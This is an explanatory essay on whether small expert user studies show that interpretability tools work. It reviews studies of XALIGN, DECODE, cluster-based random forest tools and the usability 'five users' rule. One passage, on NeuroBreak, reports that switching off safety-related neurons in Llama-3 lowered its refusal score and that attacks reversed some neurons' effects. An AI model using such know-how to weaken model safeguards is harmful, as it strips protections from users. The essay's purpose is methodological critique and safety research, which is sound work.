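# Small expert user studies as evidence that interpretability tools work

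## Interpretability tools and the expert studies used to test them

Interpretability research is the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers directly. An interpretability tool is software or a method for showing a person (or, more recently, an AI agent) why a model behaves as it does. Developers use these tools to look for errors, unfair treatment of some group, or recurring behaviors that ordinary testing has missed.

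Interpretability tools need testing, but the tests are hard to design. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as an ability to explain or present things in terms a human can understand, so nobody can tell whether a tool meets the definition until someone has tried it. The people who know enough to use these tools are scarce and busy, so researchers often compromise by watching three or four specialists use the tool and reporting what they say.

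### The main kinds of tool

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory that treats features as players. It adds them one at a time in every possible order, and a feature's score is the average change in the prediction when it is added. In practice, the software usually estimates this average. LIME alters the input many times, records how the model responds, and fits a simpler model to its behaviour near the original input. A saliency map shows such scores as a heat map over an image or text. As Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *XALIGN*, these methods often disagree about the same model, and two similar inputs can receive very different explanations.

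Concept methods start from an idea a person already has, such as stripes in a photograph. The researcher collects examples with and without stripes and records the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The researcher then looks for a pattern in the activations that separates the two sets. A further test measures how much the model's output depends on that pattern.

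Sparse autoencoders don't need such a starting idea. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations. An autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. It then reconstructs the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active entries (those above zero), so typically fewer than 1% are active for any one input. Each entry is called a "feature" and ideally stands for one thing. One feature might respond to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another to misspellings such as "freind".

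A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to read through, so researchers use tools that describe activations in words. A language model reads the snippets of text on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they share. Another language model then scores the description, for instance by trying to use it to tell activating snippets from others. Kim and colleagues object that language models both write and score the descriptions, with no independent account of what the feature means. Newer tools use a language model trained to take the activations themselves as input, instead of snippets, and answer questions about them.

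Visual interfaces let users explore the results of one or more of these methods on screen. XALIGN shows SHAP and LIME scores beside the if-then rules of the same model. DECODE helps researchers sort autoencoder features by whether their descriptions are accurate. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents an interface built for a wider audience. ELIA combines attribution with two techniques for looking inside a language model: function vectors, which are patterns of activation that stand for a task, and circuit tracing, which maps how internal components feed into one another. Another AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each chart. Errors can therefore enter when ELIA estimates what the first model is doing, when it charts that estimate, or when the second model explains the chart.

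### What happens in an expert study

In an expert user study, a small number of specialists use a tool while researchers observe, interview or survey them. The format varies little. Two examples are from 2026. The DECODE study had three participants, and the study of *RAGExplorer*, an interface for comparing systems that fetch documents before they answer a question, had four.

Kim and colleagues recruited a researcher with a master's degree and two doctoral students, who had one to three years' experience with interpretability, and paid them $70 an hour. Two of the four experts in the RAGExplorer study had already helped the tool's designers decide what it should do. Samples this small are common. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that qualitative studies in the medical literature had between 2 and 21 participants.

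Next the researchers walk the participant through the tool. This took 30 minutes for DECODE, with worked examples, and 15 minutes for RAGExplorer, with a live demonstration of every view.

The DECODE participants spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into five diagnostic categories. Each participant assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand and used a classifier to label the remaining features. The RAGExplorer participants had half an hour, during which the researchers guided them through the paper's two case studies and encouraged them to explore beyond them.

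Studies often use think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool and researchers record their voices and screens. Elmqvist and Yi warn in *Patterns for Visualization Evaluation* that talking may change how people work, and that many participants cannot put their reasoning into words.

Participants then usually fill in rating scales. In the RAGExplorer study, they scored the views, the usability and the overall workflow from one to five. The session ends with an interview, which provides the quotations used in the paper. In the DECODE study, the interview lasted 20 minutes. One DECODE participant, who had previously judged features in spreadsheets, said that "having a tool like this would have been much more convenient". Papers also report complaints, which are usually mild. Another DECODE participant, for example, found the interface dense at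 first.

In its basic form, the session has no questions with right answers, so it resembles an expert review, in which specialists judge a tool by inspecting it. For such reviews, Elmqvist and Yi recommend a written task sheet with simple questions to get the expert started and open ones later. They value the method for its low cost and the depth of what specialists notice. But they say it should not replace user studies, because it gives no way to compare two designs and experts will disagree.

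### Evaluating to improve and evaluating to prove

Whether any of this is a weakness depends on the study's purpose. Formative evaluation helps improve a tool, while summative evaluation establishes how well it works. *ExCritique* (2026), an interface for judging AI-written explanations in bulk, began with formative interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each, in which nine practitioners and researchers described how they judge explanations now and what they would want from a tool. Three of the nine did not judge explanations in their own work and drew on related tasks such as checking translations. That does little harm when the aim is to gather ideas, because a good suggestion is useful whoever makes it.

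Claiming that a finished tool works requires stronger evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool that teaches newcomers how language models generate text, randomly assigned participants to its own tutorial or to an existing one, Transformer Explainer, and then tested what each group knew. This design can show that the new tool teaches no better than the existing one, or worse.

Many expert studies fall between formative and summative evaluation. Xing, Cantareira and colleagues (2024), in *A Review and Analysis of Evaluation Practices in VIS Domain Applications*, examined 140 papers on visualization software from 2018 to 2022 and found that the vast majority reported evaluations only once the software was complete. (Earlier rounds may have been left out for lack of space.) By then it is mostly too late to improve the design, and readers will take the result as a verdict on the software.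 But the methods are still those of a formative study, in which experts see a demonstration, use the software with some guidance, and are invited to comment.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Expert comment has a second problem, which is specific to explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it matches what drives the model, and it can be either one without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was right.

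Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it. If the explanation is false, being convincing makes it more harmful. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. On this view, human judgement measures an explanation's plausibility.

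They extend the argument to tests of performance with a thought experiment. Suppose a tool highlights random content words in the model's input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so their decisions improve. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The users have learned when to trust the model while forming a false belief about which words it relied on, and a test that scores only their decisions will measure the improvement without detecting the false belief.

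Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They point instead to automated tests such as erasure, which means deleting the words that a heat-map marks as most important and seeing whether the output changes. Their rule seems right about people's opinions of an explanation, but it is probably too broad if it excludes people from the tests altogether. Researchers sometimes have ground truth, a fact about the model that they know independently of the tool, for instance because they deliberately trained a flaw into it. They can then mark a participant's conclusion as right or wrong, however convincing the participant found the explanation.

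Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations make people feel that they understand more, but have mixed effects on measured understanding. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that an explanation can make users falsely believe they understand a model. They compare this to a well-known experiment in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a copying machine when given a reason with no content. Small expert studies mostly collect sincere reports of understanding, which are therefore weak evidence that the experts understood.

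### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what task they do. The most demanding level, which they call application-grounded, has real users do the real task. If the tool is for doctors, doctors diagnose patients with its help and the researchers assess the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a good comparison is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped.

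The middle level, human-grounded evaluation, gives people a simplified task so that laypeople can take part in larger numbers. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Success at this task is called simulatability. Researchers can use the task to identify some explanations that merely sound good, because participants misled about the model will tend to predict its output badly.

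Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a proxy for interpretability without human participants. For example, a researcher might show that a new method produces sparser models (ones that use fewer features) than rival methods do. This result is evidence that the models are more interpretable only if earlier experiments have shown that people find sparser models easier to understand.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues place their own evaluation, with three specialists, nearest to the first level, because domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. The setting fits, but Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a result on the task itself, such as more errors identified or new facts found. A participant's statement that a display was useful is not such a result. Small expert studies often have the realistic setting of the first level but don't measure results on the task.

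This appears to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg, who deny that better performance shows faithfulness, but the two papers address different questions. Better task performance may be enough for a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses. But a tool that improves decisions while misdescribing the model could be dangerous for an auditor checking the model for hidden flaws.

### How common human evaluation is

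Critics of the field most readily quote a figure from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Working with a librarian, the team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research literature. A narrower search for signs of human testing left 253. After reading these, the team set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in the remaining 128, or 0.7% of the original total.

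The percentage is best treated as a lower bound. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" immediately or almost immediately before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "User evaluation" meets this requirement, but "user study", the most common term, does not, and neither do "participants", "expert feedback" or "think-aloud". The abstract of XALIGN reports "an expert evaluation with three specialists"; a paper with that wording would have been counted among the 18,254 but not the 253. The larger total also includes papers that don't claim to help a user, such as those that apply explanations to a scientific problem.

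Rong and colleagues did include "user study" and "participant" in their search terms, and they found their 97 papers in five years of only nine conferences. Suh and colleagues' count of 128 in all of Scopus over a decade therefore seems too low, though they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably the better estimate for papers that propose an explanation method, and it is still low.

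Of the 128 studies reviewed, thirteen did not report how many people took part. Several relied on two or three domain experts, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. Some asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

### How expert comment became acceptable evidence

The small expert study came to interpretability largely through visualization research, which studies how to show data in pictures. That field had struggled with evaluation for years. Elmqvist and Yi cite a count of 850 visualization papers, 489 of which contained no evaluation. They mock the habit of "validation through awesome example", in which researchers print attractive pictures and hope to convince readers.

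In *A Systematic Review on the Practice of Evaluating Visualization* (2013), Isenberg, Isenberg and colleagues reviewed 581 papers from ten years of the main IEEE visualization conference between 1997 and 2012. Of the evaluations they found, 46% inspected the resulting images and 35% measured the algorithm's performance, such as its speed, so 81% had no human participants. Studies with participants rose steadily in the last six years of the period, but more than a quarter of them did not make clear how many people took part.

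Researchers had good reason to turn to experts, because visualization tools support open-ended work, such as exploring an unfamiliar dataset, that does not divide neatly into timed tasks with correct answers. Isenberg and colleagues accept this. They call expert feedback valid and important and reject the idea that every evaluation must be a statistical test. They object to a lack of rigour, and they caricature weak evaluations as authors showing the tool to their collaborating experts "and they really liked it".

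A decade later, Xing and colleagues counted 224 evaluation sessions in the 140 papers they reviewed. The sessions most often assessed users' experience of the software or how well it helped them analyse data, and were commonly presented as case studies with expert comments. Sessions with more expert participants tended to have fewer of them. The most common application was explaining or developing AI models. Xing and colleagues still saw a need to advise authors against reporting superficial praise, and suggested including some of the criticism.

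Most of these studies stop at interviews, but Kim and colleagues also measured how accurate the labels were. All three of their experts thought one of DECODE's charts was effective for following how the automatic labelling was settling down. The researchers scored the labels from each session against a reference set of 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally, the three sessions scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, while fixed numerical thresholds with no expert involved scored 0.36. The labels that experts gave by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, far better than those the classifier spread from them, though the reference set leaned towards features that are hard to label automatically. The reference set was also one author's judgement, made with a language model's help, because there is no independent record of what the features mean. Studies that rely on interviews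 alone leave open what experts' reports that a tool helped can show about the tool or the model.

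## What a typical small expert study shows, claim by claim

When experts report that a tool helped, they may mean that they could use the controls, that they enjoyed the session, or that they learned something true about the model. Papers tend to summarize all three as "the tool works." Each claim needs different evidence, and a small expert study usually provides it for only some of them.

### Six claims inside "the tool works"

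*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) distinguishes four things researchers can measure: the quality of an explanation judged on its own, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), and how well the user and the system perform together. For expert studies, slightly finer categories are useful.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
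|---|---|---|
| People can operate the tool | Participants complete set steps and read the display correctly without help | They get stuck, misread charts or need the researcher to step in |
| They like it | They give good ratings and favourable comments, and felt free to complain | They complain, or prefer the method they already have |
| They would use it | They go back to it for their own work after the study | They have access to it and return to their old method |
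| They believe they understand the model | They say so about a particular prediction or behaviour | They say they are unsure |
| What they believe is true | Their specific statements match facts that someone established without the tool | The statements are false, or no better than guesses |
| They do a real task better than without it | They find more errors or decide better than similar people who lack the tool | They do no better, or worse |

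Claims further down the table are harder to establish, but establishing one does not establish those above it. For example, people can do good work with software they dislike. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, users shown meaningless highlights made better decisions while holding a false belief about the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) treats it as a hypothesis, "not to be taken for granted", that a measure of performance also measures the quality of a user's mental model.

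Participants are the best authority on whether they like a tool and whether they feel they understand a model, provided they aren't just being polite. They are less reliable about whether they will use the tool later. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, interviewed researchers who build visual analytics systems, which combine automated analysis with interactive displays. One said that many such systems never reach practical use because they are too complex to understand. Participants also have no special authority on whether their beliefs about the model are true.

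Most of the evidence researchers collect bears on the upper part of the table. Wu and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers presenting such systems at the main visualization conference of 2021. In 22 of them, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants per study. They interviewed participants for their opinions in 21 of those studies and measured task performance in one. Only three of the 30 papers included a controlled comparison with another system.

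### Three experts and a weather dataset

The XALIGN study by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues is worth working through in full because they describe it candidly. The tool explains random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of tests such as "is the temperature below this value?" XALIGN draws a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values. A cell's colour shows how strongly that range pushes the prediction towards or away from a class, and a square on top shows how many of the forest's rules use that range. Users see one grid for LIME and one for each of two versions of SHAP, and look for places where the methods or the rules conflict.

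For the evaluation, the forest sorted weather events by whether ice in clouds appeared in a weather simulation, in real observations, or in both. Two of the three participants were visualization experts, one with deep knowledge of attribution and rule-based models and one who regularly worked with attribution displays. The third worked with data from the weather simulation. Each had a single think-aloud interview. After a walkthrough on a credit dataset, participants did interpretation tasks to confirm that they could read the display, answered open questions about what they noticed, rated statements on a five-point scale, and gave general feedback.

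The study is reasonable evidence that people can operate the tool. Participants found the attribution display fairly easy to read, although the weather specialist struggled to relate it to the rules. Scores on the interpretation tasks would be better evidence than these impressions, but the paper doesn't report any. The study is also good evidence that these three people liked the tool, which they called compact and uncluttered, but three ratings are very weak evidence of what proportion of other experts would agree.

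All three participants strongly agreed that they would use the display on other datasets, and all had datasets in mind. These are stated intentions, and the researchers write that the study provides initial feedback "and not evidence of long-term use". To test for long-term use, they would have to give participants the software and see who still opened it some weeks later.

The tool is meant to help people understand a model, but its ratings were weakest for understanding and strongest for future use. All three participants agreed that they could identify which features were driving the prediction, but only one agreed that "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. These answers are compatible, because someone can see that temperature and cloud cover matter without seeing how they combine, and participants did find it harder to work out why the model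 made a particular prediction.

The doubts may even count in the tool's favor, since a display that exposes conflicts between explanations should leave people less certain than a single tidy chart would. But a merely confusing display would produce the same answers, and the study provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

The experts agreed that they could identify which features were driving the prediction, but this too is only a report of what they believed, and they could easily have been mistaken. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that a large square means that many rules mention a feature, which may still have little effect on the prediction. In the weather data, the minimum height of an event has large squares and mostly pale colours. An expert who judged by the squares would overrate its effect and could still tick "agree". To check this, the researchers could have asked each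 expert to name the most influential features, then shuffled each feature's values among the events and counted how many predictions changed.

All three also agreed that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model, which means relying on it when it is wrong. To test this, participants would have to accept or reject a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without the display. The tool would pass if they accepted fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. The published procedure includes no such decisions, so these ratings are participants' forecasts of their own behaviour. The study also had no comparison tool or condition, so it cannot show whether anyone does a real task better with XALIGN.

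Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the evaluation formative and preliminary, and list as limitations that it had few participants, no comparison and only one person who knew the weather data. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (2019) holds that the worth of expert opinion in a case study depends mainly on how well the experts know the problem domain, and secondly on how well they know the tool. In the XALIGN study, the only person who could judge whether an explanation made meteorological sense also had the most trouble reading it.

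The abstract is more careful than most, since it gives the number of participants and mentions the difficulty with the rules. But it also reports that the experts found the tool useful "for avoiding over-trust in predictions", as if they had experienced this benefit rather than expected it. It omits the doubts about understanding and the lack of a comparison. A more accurate summary would be that three specialists liked the display and expected it to make them more cautious, and that two of them were unsure why the model had made its prediction.

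### When someone checks the experts' conclusions

In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) tested a different tool for random forests, which groups similar trees and draws a summary of each group. They recruited two experts who had not helped build it. The experts practised on a simple dataset about penguins, then examined a forest that classifies glass samples into six types from nine measurements, such as barium content, with 84% accuracy.

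Some of the session's six tasks had answers that the researchers could check. The experts had to say which features mattered most, how well the model performed and which type of glass it misclassified most often. Sondag and colleagues report that both experts did well on these. The answers to the last two questions can be calculated independently from the model's predictions and the true labels. But the tool also shows both answers on screen, in a table of correct and incorrect classifications, so a correct answer mainly shows that the expert could find and read the table.

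The other tasks were closer to what an interpretability tool is for. The experts were asked how the forest recognises glass from headlamps and why it misclassifies one of the building types. They found several factors but were unsure whether they had enough information. One expert did not know how to judge how well the groups represented the whole forest. The other gave an answer, but the paper does not report whether it was right. As with XALIGN, the experts were confident about what the display showed directly and much less confident about why the model behaved as it did.

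Both experts also filled in two questionnaires. They gave the tool 70 and 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, where the usual average is 68. On ICE-T, a questionnaire about the value of a visualization, they gave it 6.02 and 5.65 out of 7. Sondag and colleagues conclude that the participants found the system usable and useful, which is a fair reading of two people's opinions. In the abstract, however, they write that a case study and this user study "demonstrate the efficacy of our approach". That suggests the tool helps people reach correct conclusions about a forest, but they don't report whether the experts' conclusions were correct on the harder tasks.

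*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for studying how neurons (here, small sets of a language model's parameters) contribute to the model's refusal of harmful requests. Three security experts from outside the project took part in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. One investigated how the safety mechanisms of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, hold up under attack, and another investigated how they fail. The third reviewed the process and the findings, so only one person carried out each analysis.

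In interviews, the experts gave the tool the usual praise. The one who studied how robust the mechanisms are said that it let him "confirm intuitive ideas". On its own, that comment is a reason for concern, because a misleading tool can confirm a hunch as easily as a good one. The study is valuable because he could also switch neurons off and see whether the model became less safe.

He expected the neurons that the tool classed as suppressing harmful content to support the model's refusals. When he switched them off throughout the model, its safety score fell from 0.6 to 0.2, while its general abilities hardly changed. He then tested neurons that the tool classed as promoting harmful content. Switching these off in one late layer seemed to make the model safer, according to a display based on the tool's own interpretation of the model's internal activity. If the labels were reliable, switching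 these neurons off throughout the model should have raised the safety score, but the score fell to 0.5. An interview alone would probably not have given reason to doubt the labels.

The expert revised his view and proposed that some of these neurons support protective ones in later layers. He had evidence of links between the two groups, but he arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and the paper describes no further test that could have refuted it. The fall to 0.5 might also have come from general damage caused by disabling so many neurons. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help show whether it did.

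Zhang and colleagues also tested a suggestion from the expert who studied failures. He had noticed that certain neurons reversed their effect when an attack succeeded, and proposed giving some of them more weight during further safety training. The researchers trained the model this way and compared it, on examples held out from the analysis, with a fully retrained model, two existing methods that train far fewer parameters, and a version of their own method that treated all the candidate safety neurons alike. The model trained according to the expert's advice performed best overall. The comparison with the equal-treatment version is the most informative, because both versions started from the same candidates and differed in whether they used his advice.

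In this study, an expert's conclusion passed an independent test. The result is good evidence that his advice was useful for training this model, and somewhat weaker evidence that he correctly explained why the defences fail. It doesn't show how much NeuroBreak contributed, because no expert attempted the same analysis without it. A capable researcher with a plain ranked list of neurons might have given the same advice.

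### Case studies chosen by a tool's developers

Papers often include a case study to cover what the expert sessions did not. In a case study, the developers apply the tool to a dataset and describe what they find. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, found that of 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021, about 48% had case studies, about 32% had interviews and fewer than 7% had experiments. He points out that a case study cannot show that a tool caused an effect on its users. Wu and colleagues found that several self-described case studies were scenarios about a hypothetical user, and two of the researchers they interviewed refused to count such scenarios as evaluation.

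The choice of example is part of the problem. Developers know their tool and will naturally print an example that shows its strengths, and readers do not see the examples that led nowhere. Sondag and colleagues sensibly chose the glass data because it is well known, fairly complex, and has few enough features and types for their display to handle. This makes the demonstration clear, but the example could not show how the display performs on data beyond those limits. Sometimes the expert session reuses the developers' examples. In the *RAGExplorer* study, the experts followed the paper's own examples and so started from discoveries that the developers had already made.

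A more serious problem is that a false account can look as convincing as a true one. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences that activated it most. In one dataset, these sentences suggested that the neuron stood for something like song titles. Two other datasets each suggested a different meaning. A case study using any one of these datasets would have been persuasive but wrong about what the neuron does in general.

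*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper collects similar results for AI. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their parameters are random. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. If a tool's developers could explain that network just as plausibly, their explanation of the trained network is weak evidence that the tool works.

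The credit example in the XALIGN paper has a related weakness, because it is hard to imagine a result that would have led Kathirgamanathan and colleagues to conclude that the tool had failed. When LIME, both versions of SHAP and the rules all linked low savings to bad credit risk, the researchers took this as a sign of a stable pattern. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed with one another but the rules gave the opposite direction, and the researchers took this as a useful warning. Both readings are reasonable, but they let both agreement and disagreement count in the tool's favour. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, since both versions of SHAP estimate the same quantity. The researchers caution that "agreement does not mean that the model is correct".

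*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and advises researchers to turn those intuitions into hypotheses that could fail. In the glass case study, Sondag and colleagues suggest that dropping any of the nine measurements might make it harder to tell two types of glass apart, because the trees use all of them. They also infer that the classification of one sample is sensitive to small changes in its sodium, barium and iron. Anyone with the data could test the first claim by retraining the forest without one measurement, and the second by slightly changing the sample's values and seeing whether its classification changes. Such a check turns a case study into real evidence about the model, as the switching-off tests did for NeuroBreak, but it cannot show that other people would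 reach the same conclusions.

### The case for small studies

Developers of specialised tools have a good reply to much of this. Few people may be able to use such a tool, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that they deliberately chose a small panel of specialists over a large convenience sample. Even Suh and colleagues, who criticise the field severely, accept that experts are hard to recruit, especially those not already working on the tool. Several researchers whom Wu and colleagues interviewed added that many domains have no fair baseline. Zhang explains that experiments on whole systems are difficult because people approach the same task differently. When comparing several AI models, for example, one person will go model by model and another feature by feature. Letting them choose makes the results hard to compare, but prescribing one method may force some people to use one they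 don't know.

The developers can also say that they asked for feedback and got it. XALIGN's participants wanted to see the three classes side by side, so the researchers added a tab for this, which they have not yet evaluated. Sondag and colleagues learned that their control for choosing the level of grouping was not intuitive. *What Do We Actually Learn from Evaluations in the "Heroic Era" of Visualization?* (2020) compares papers of this kind to medical reports on a single patient. On this view, such papers show that a new design can do something, and later research can establish whether it is useful or better than the alternatives.

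This is a convincing answer to anyone who demands a controlled experiment for every new tool, but it does not justify claims that go beyond feedback. Researchers can still check experts' conclusions when few experts are available. Each NeuroBreak analysis came from one person, and the tests were still informative. The shortage does make it difficult to compare people who have a tool with people who don't.

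Even a study with a comparison can make a tool look better than it is. Suh and colleagues found studies in which participants chose between the new explanation and one that was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* reports that the few evaluations in realistic settings have also had design flaws, which generally led researchers to overestimate how useful the methods were.

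The medical analogy also holds only if the later research is done. Sondag and colleagues write that the existing tools for random forests cannot currently be compared properly, because their developers have tested them on tasks and datasets that differ too much.

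## How many participants are enough, and for which question

Researchers who test software on a few people can cite a well-known rule that five users are enough. The rule comes from usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product to find problems with its design. Dix (2011), in *Are five users enough?*, counts it among the most cited and most misunderstood sayings in the field. He argues that the right number depends on the question, and may be one suitable user or a thousand.

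### Where the number five comes from

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, supplied the formula behind the rule. Suppose that an interface has N problems, and that each user has a probability λ of running into any one of them. A user then misses that problem with probability 1 − λ. If users don't influence one another, i users will all miss it with probability (1 − λ)^i. The number of problems that at least one of them finds is therefore, on average,

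Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to results from 11 interfaces. Ordinary users attempted tasks on five of them, and evaluators inspected the other six against established usability principles, a form of expert review. The average λ was 0.31. At that value, five users find 84% of the problems, and each further user mostly finds problems that earlier users already found.

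λ varies widely around this average. For an office system that combined a spreadsheet, a word processor and other programs, λ was only 0.12, so five users would find less than half of the problems. The table gives the share of problems found for several values of λ.

| λ | 3 users | 5 users | 10 users | 15 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (average of the studies) | 67% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
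| 0.12 (office system) | 32% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 23% | 40% | 54% |

Fifteen people tested the office system and found 145 problems, 76 of which only one person encountered. Nielsen and Landauer took this to suggest that more problems remained. An interpretability tool with several linked displays is probably closer to this case than to the average.

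But λ rises with expertise. Three groups of evaluators inspected the same telephone banking system. λ was 0.21 for 31 people with no special training, 0.38 for 19 usability specialists, and 0.58 for 14 specialists who also knew that kind of interface. The formula predicts that five people from the last group would find 99% of the problems, and five untrained people would find 69%. This is an argument for small expert panels, as long as the aim is to find design problems.

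The formula assumes that each test is independent of the others, that finding one problem doesn't affect the chance of finding another, and that a single average λ can stand for all the problems. Nielsen and Landauer acknowledge that these are simplifications. The last can make the estimate much too high. If half of the problems have a λ of 0.57 and half have a λ of 0.05, the average is still 0.31, but five users will find nearly all of the first half and 23% of the second, or 61% overall instead of 84%. Sauro concludes in *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* that the 85% figure applies only to problems that affect about a third of users or more, and only if everyone attempts the same tasks with clear goals. People who are only asked to look around and comment end up in different parts of the software, and many expert sessions include a period of this kind of free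 exploration.

In Nielsen and Landauer's example of a medium-to-large project, adding users was worth the cost up to the fifteenth. The ratio of benefit to cost was highest at about three, and they favoured small tests because designers can fix what they find and then test again. Nielsen (2000) made the advice famous in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*. He recommends that a team with the money for 15 users run three rounds of five and improve the design between rounds. If the product has two distinct groups of users, he recommends three or four people from each. The XALIGN panel, with two visualization experts and one weather specialist, was too small by this standard. Nielsen's case for five users also depends on repeated rounds, so it does not justify testing a finished tool once on five people.

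### How well the rule holds up

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, had 60 people test the same software, then drew random sets of five from the 60 and checked what share of the problems each set had found. Some sets found 99% and others only 55%. The average was 85%, according to *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015), a review written at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The five-user rule was therefore right on average, but a team usually runs one study and can't tell how close its five users came to that average. The worst set of ten users found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. Even these figures may overstate how much small samples find, since they are shares of the problems found by the 60 people, who may have missed others.

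The rule has done much worse in some tests. Fox describes Spool and Schroeder's test of websites that sold music and videos. On one site, the first five users found 35% of the problems, and new problems kept appearing through all 18 users.

Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, object that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences and that people who apply it set λ too optimistically. When they re-examined their own data, they found that the formula held for a simple count of problems, but that the results could have been highly misleading once they considered how frequent and severe the problems were. This objection is serious for interpretability tools, because five users might find 84% of a tool's problems and still miss the one that makes people read a chart backwards.

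In *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013) defend the formula but not its automatic use. Of 50 later publications that cited Nielsen and Landauer, they found that 31 simply adopted the five-user assumption, often after acknowledging its limits. They think five is a safe choice where missing problems would do little harm, where each evaluator is known to find about 30% of problems, or where a team must decide quickly and safety is not at stake.

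In other cases, Borsci and colleagues recommend estimating λ, the average share of problems each participant finds, during the study instead of assuming it. The team records which participant revealed which problem, calculates λ, and adds participants until the estimated share found by the whole group reaches a target, usually 80–85%, or 90–95% for products where safety matters. Borsci and colleagues also track the proportion of problems that only one person revealed. In the office system it was 52%, a warning that the sample was too small or too mixed.

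Small samples make λ look higher than it is, because problems that nobody has found are missing from the record. With five participants, at least one in five has revealed every problem on the list, so the raw estimate cannot fall below 0.20 however obscure the remaining problems are. Borsci and colleagues give a correction that the usability researcher Lewis developed:

adjusted λ = ½ [λ / (1 + s) + (λ − 1/n)(1 − 1/n)]

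Here n is the number of participants and s is the share of known problems that only one participant revealed. Suppose five participants give a raw λ of 0.35 and s is 0.5. The adjusted λ is then 0.18, which lowers the estimated share of problems found from 88% to 62%.

### Why the rule does not transfer to correct conclusions

With these precautions, the rule is good advice for developers who want to improve an interface. If one expert overlooks a control because it is badly placed, the developers have enough reason to move it without knowing what proportion of experts would overlook it.

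To judge whether a tool leads people to the truth about a model, we need to know what proportion of its users reach a correct conclusion. If only one in five does, a study with five users will still produce at least one correct conclusion about two-thirds of the time, and the developers will have a success to report. The formula gives the chance of seeing something at least once, so it is of little use for estimating that proportion.

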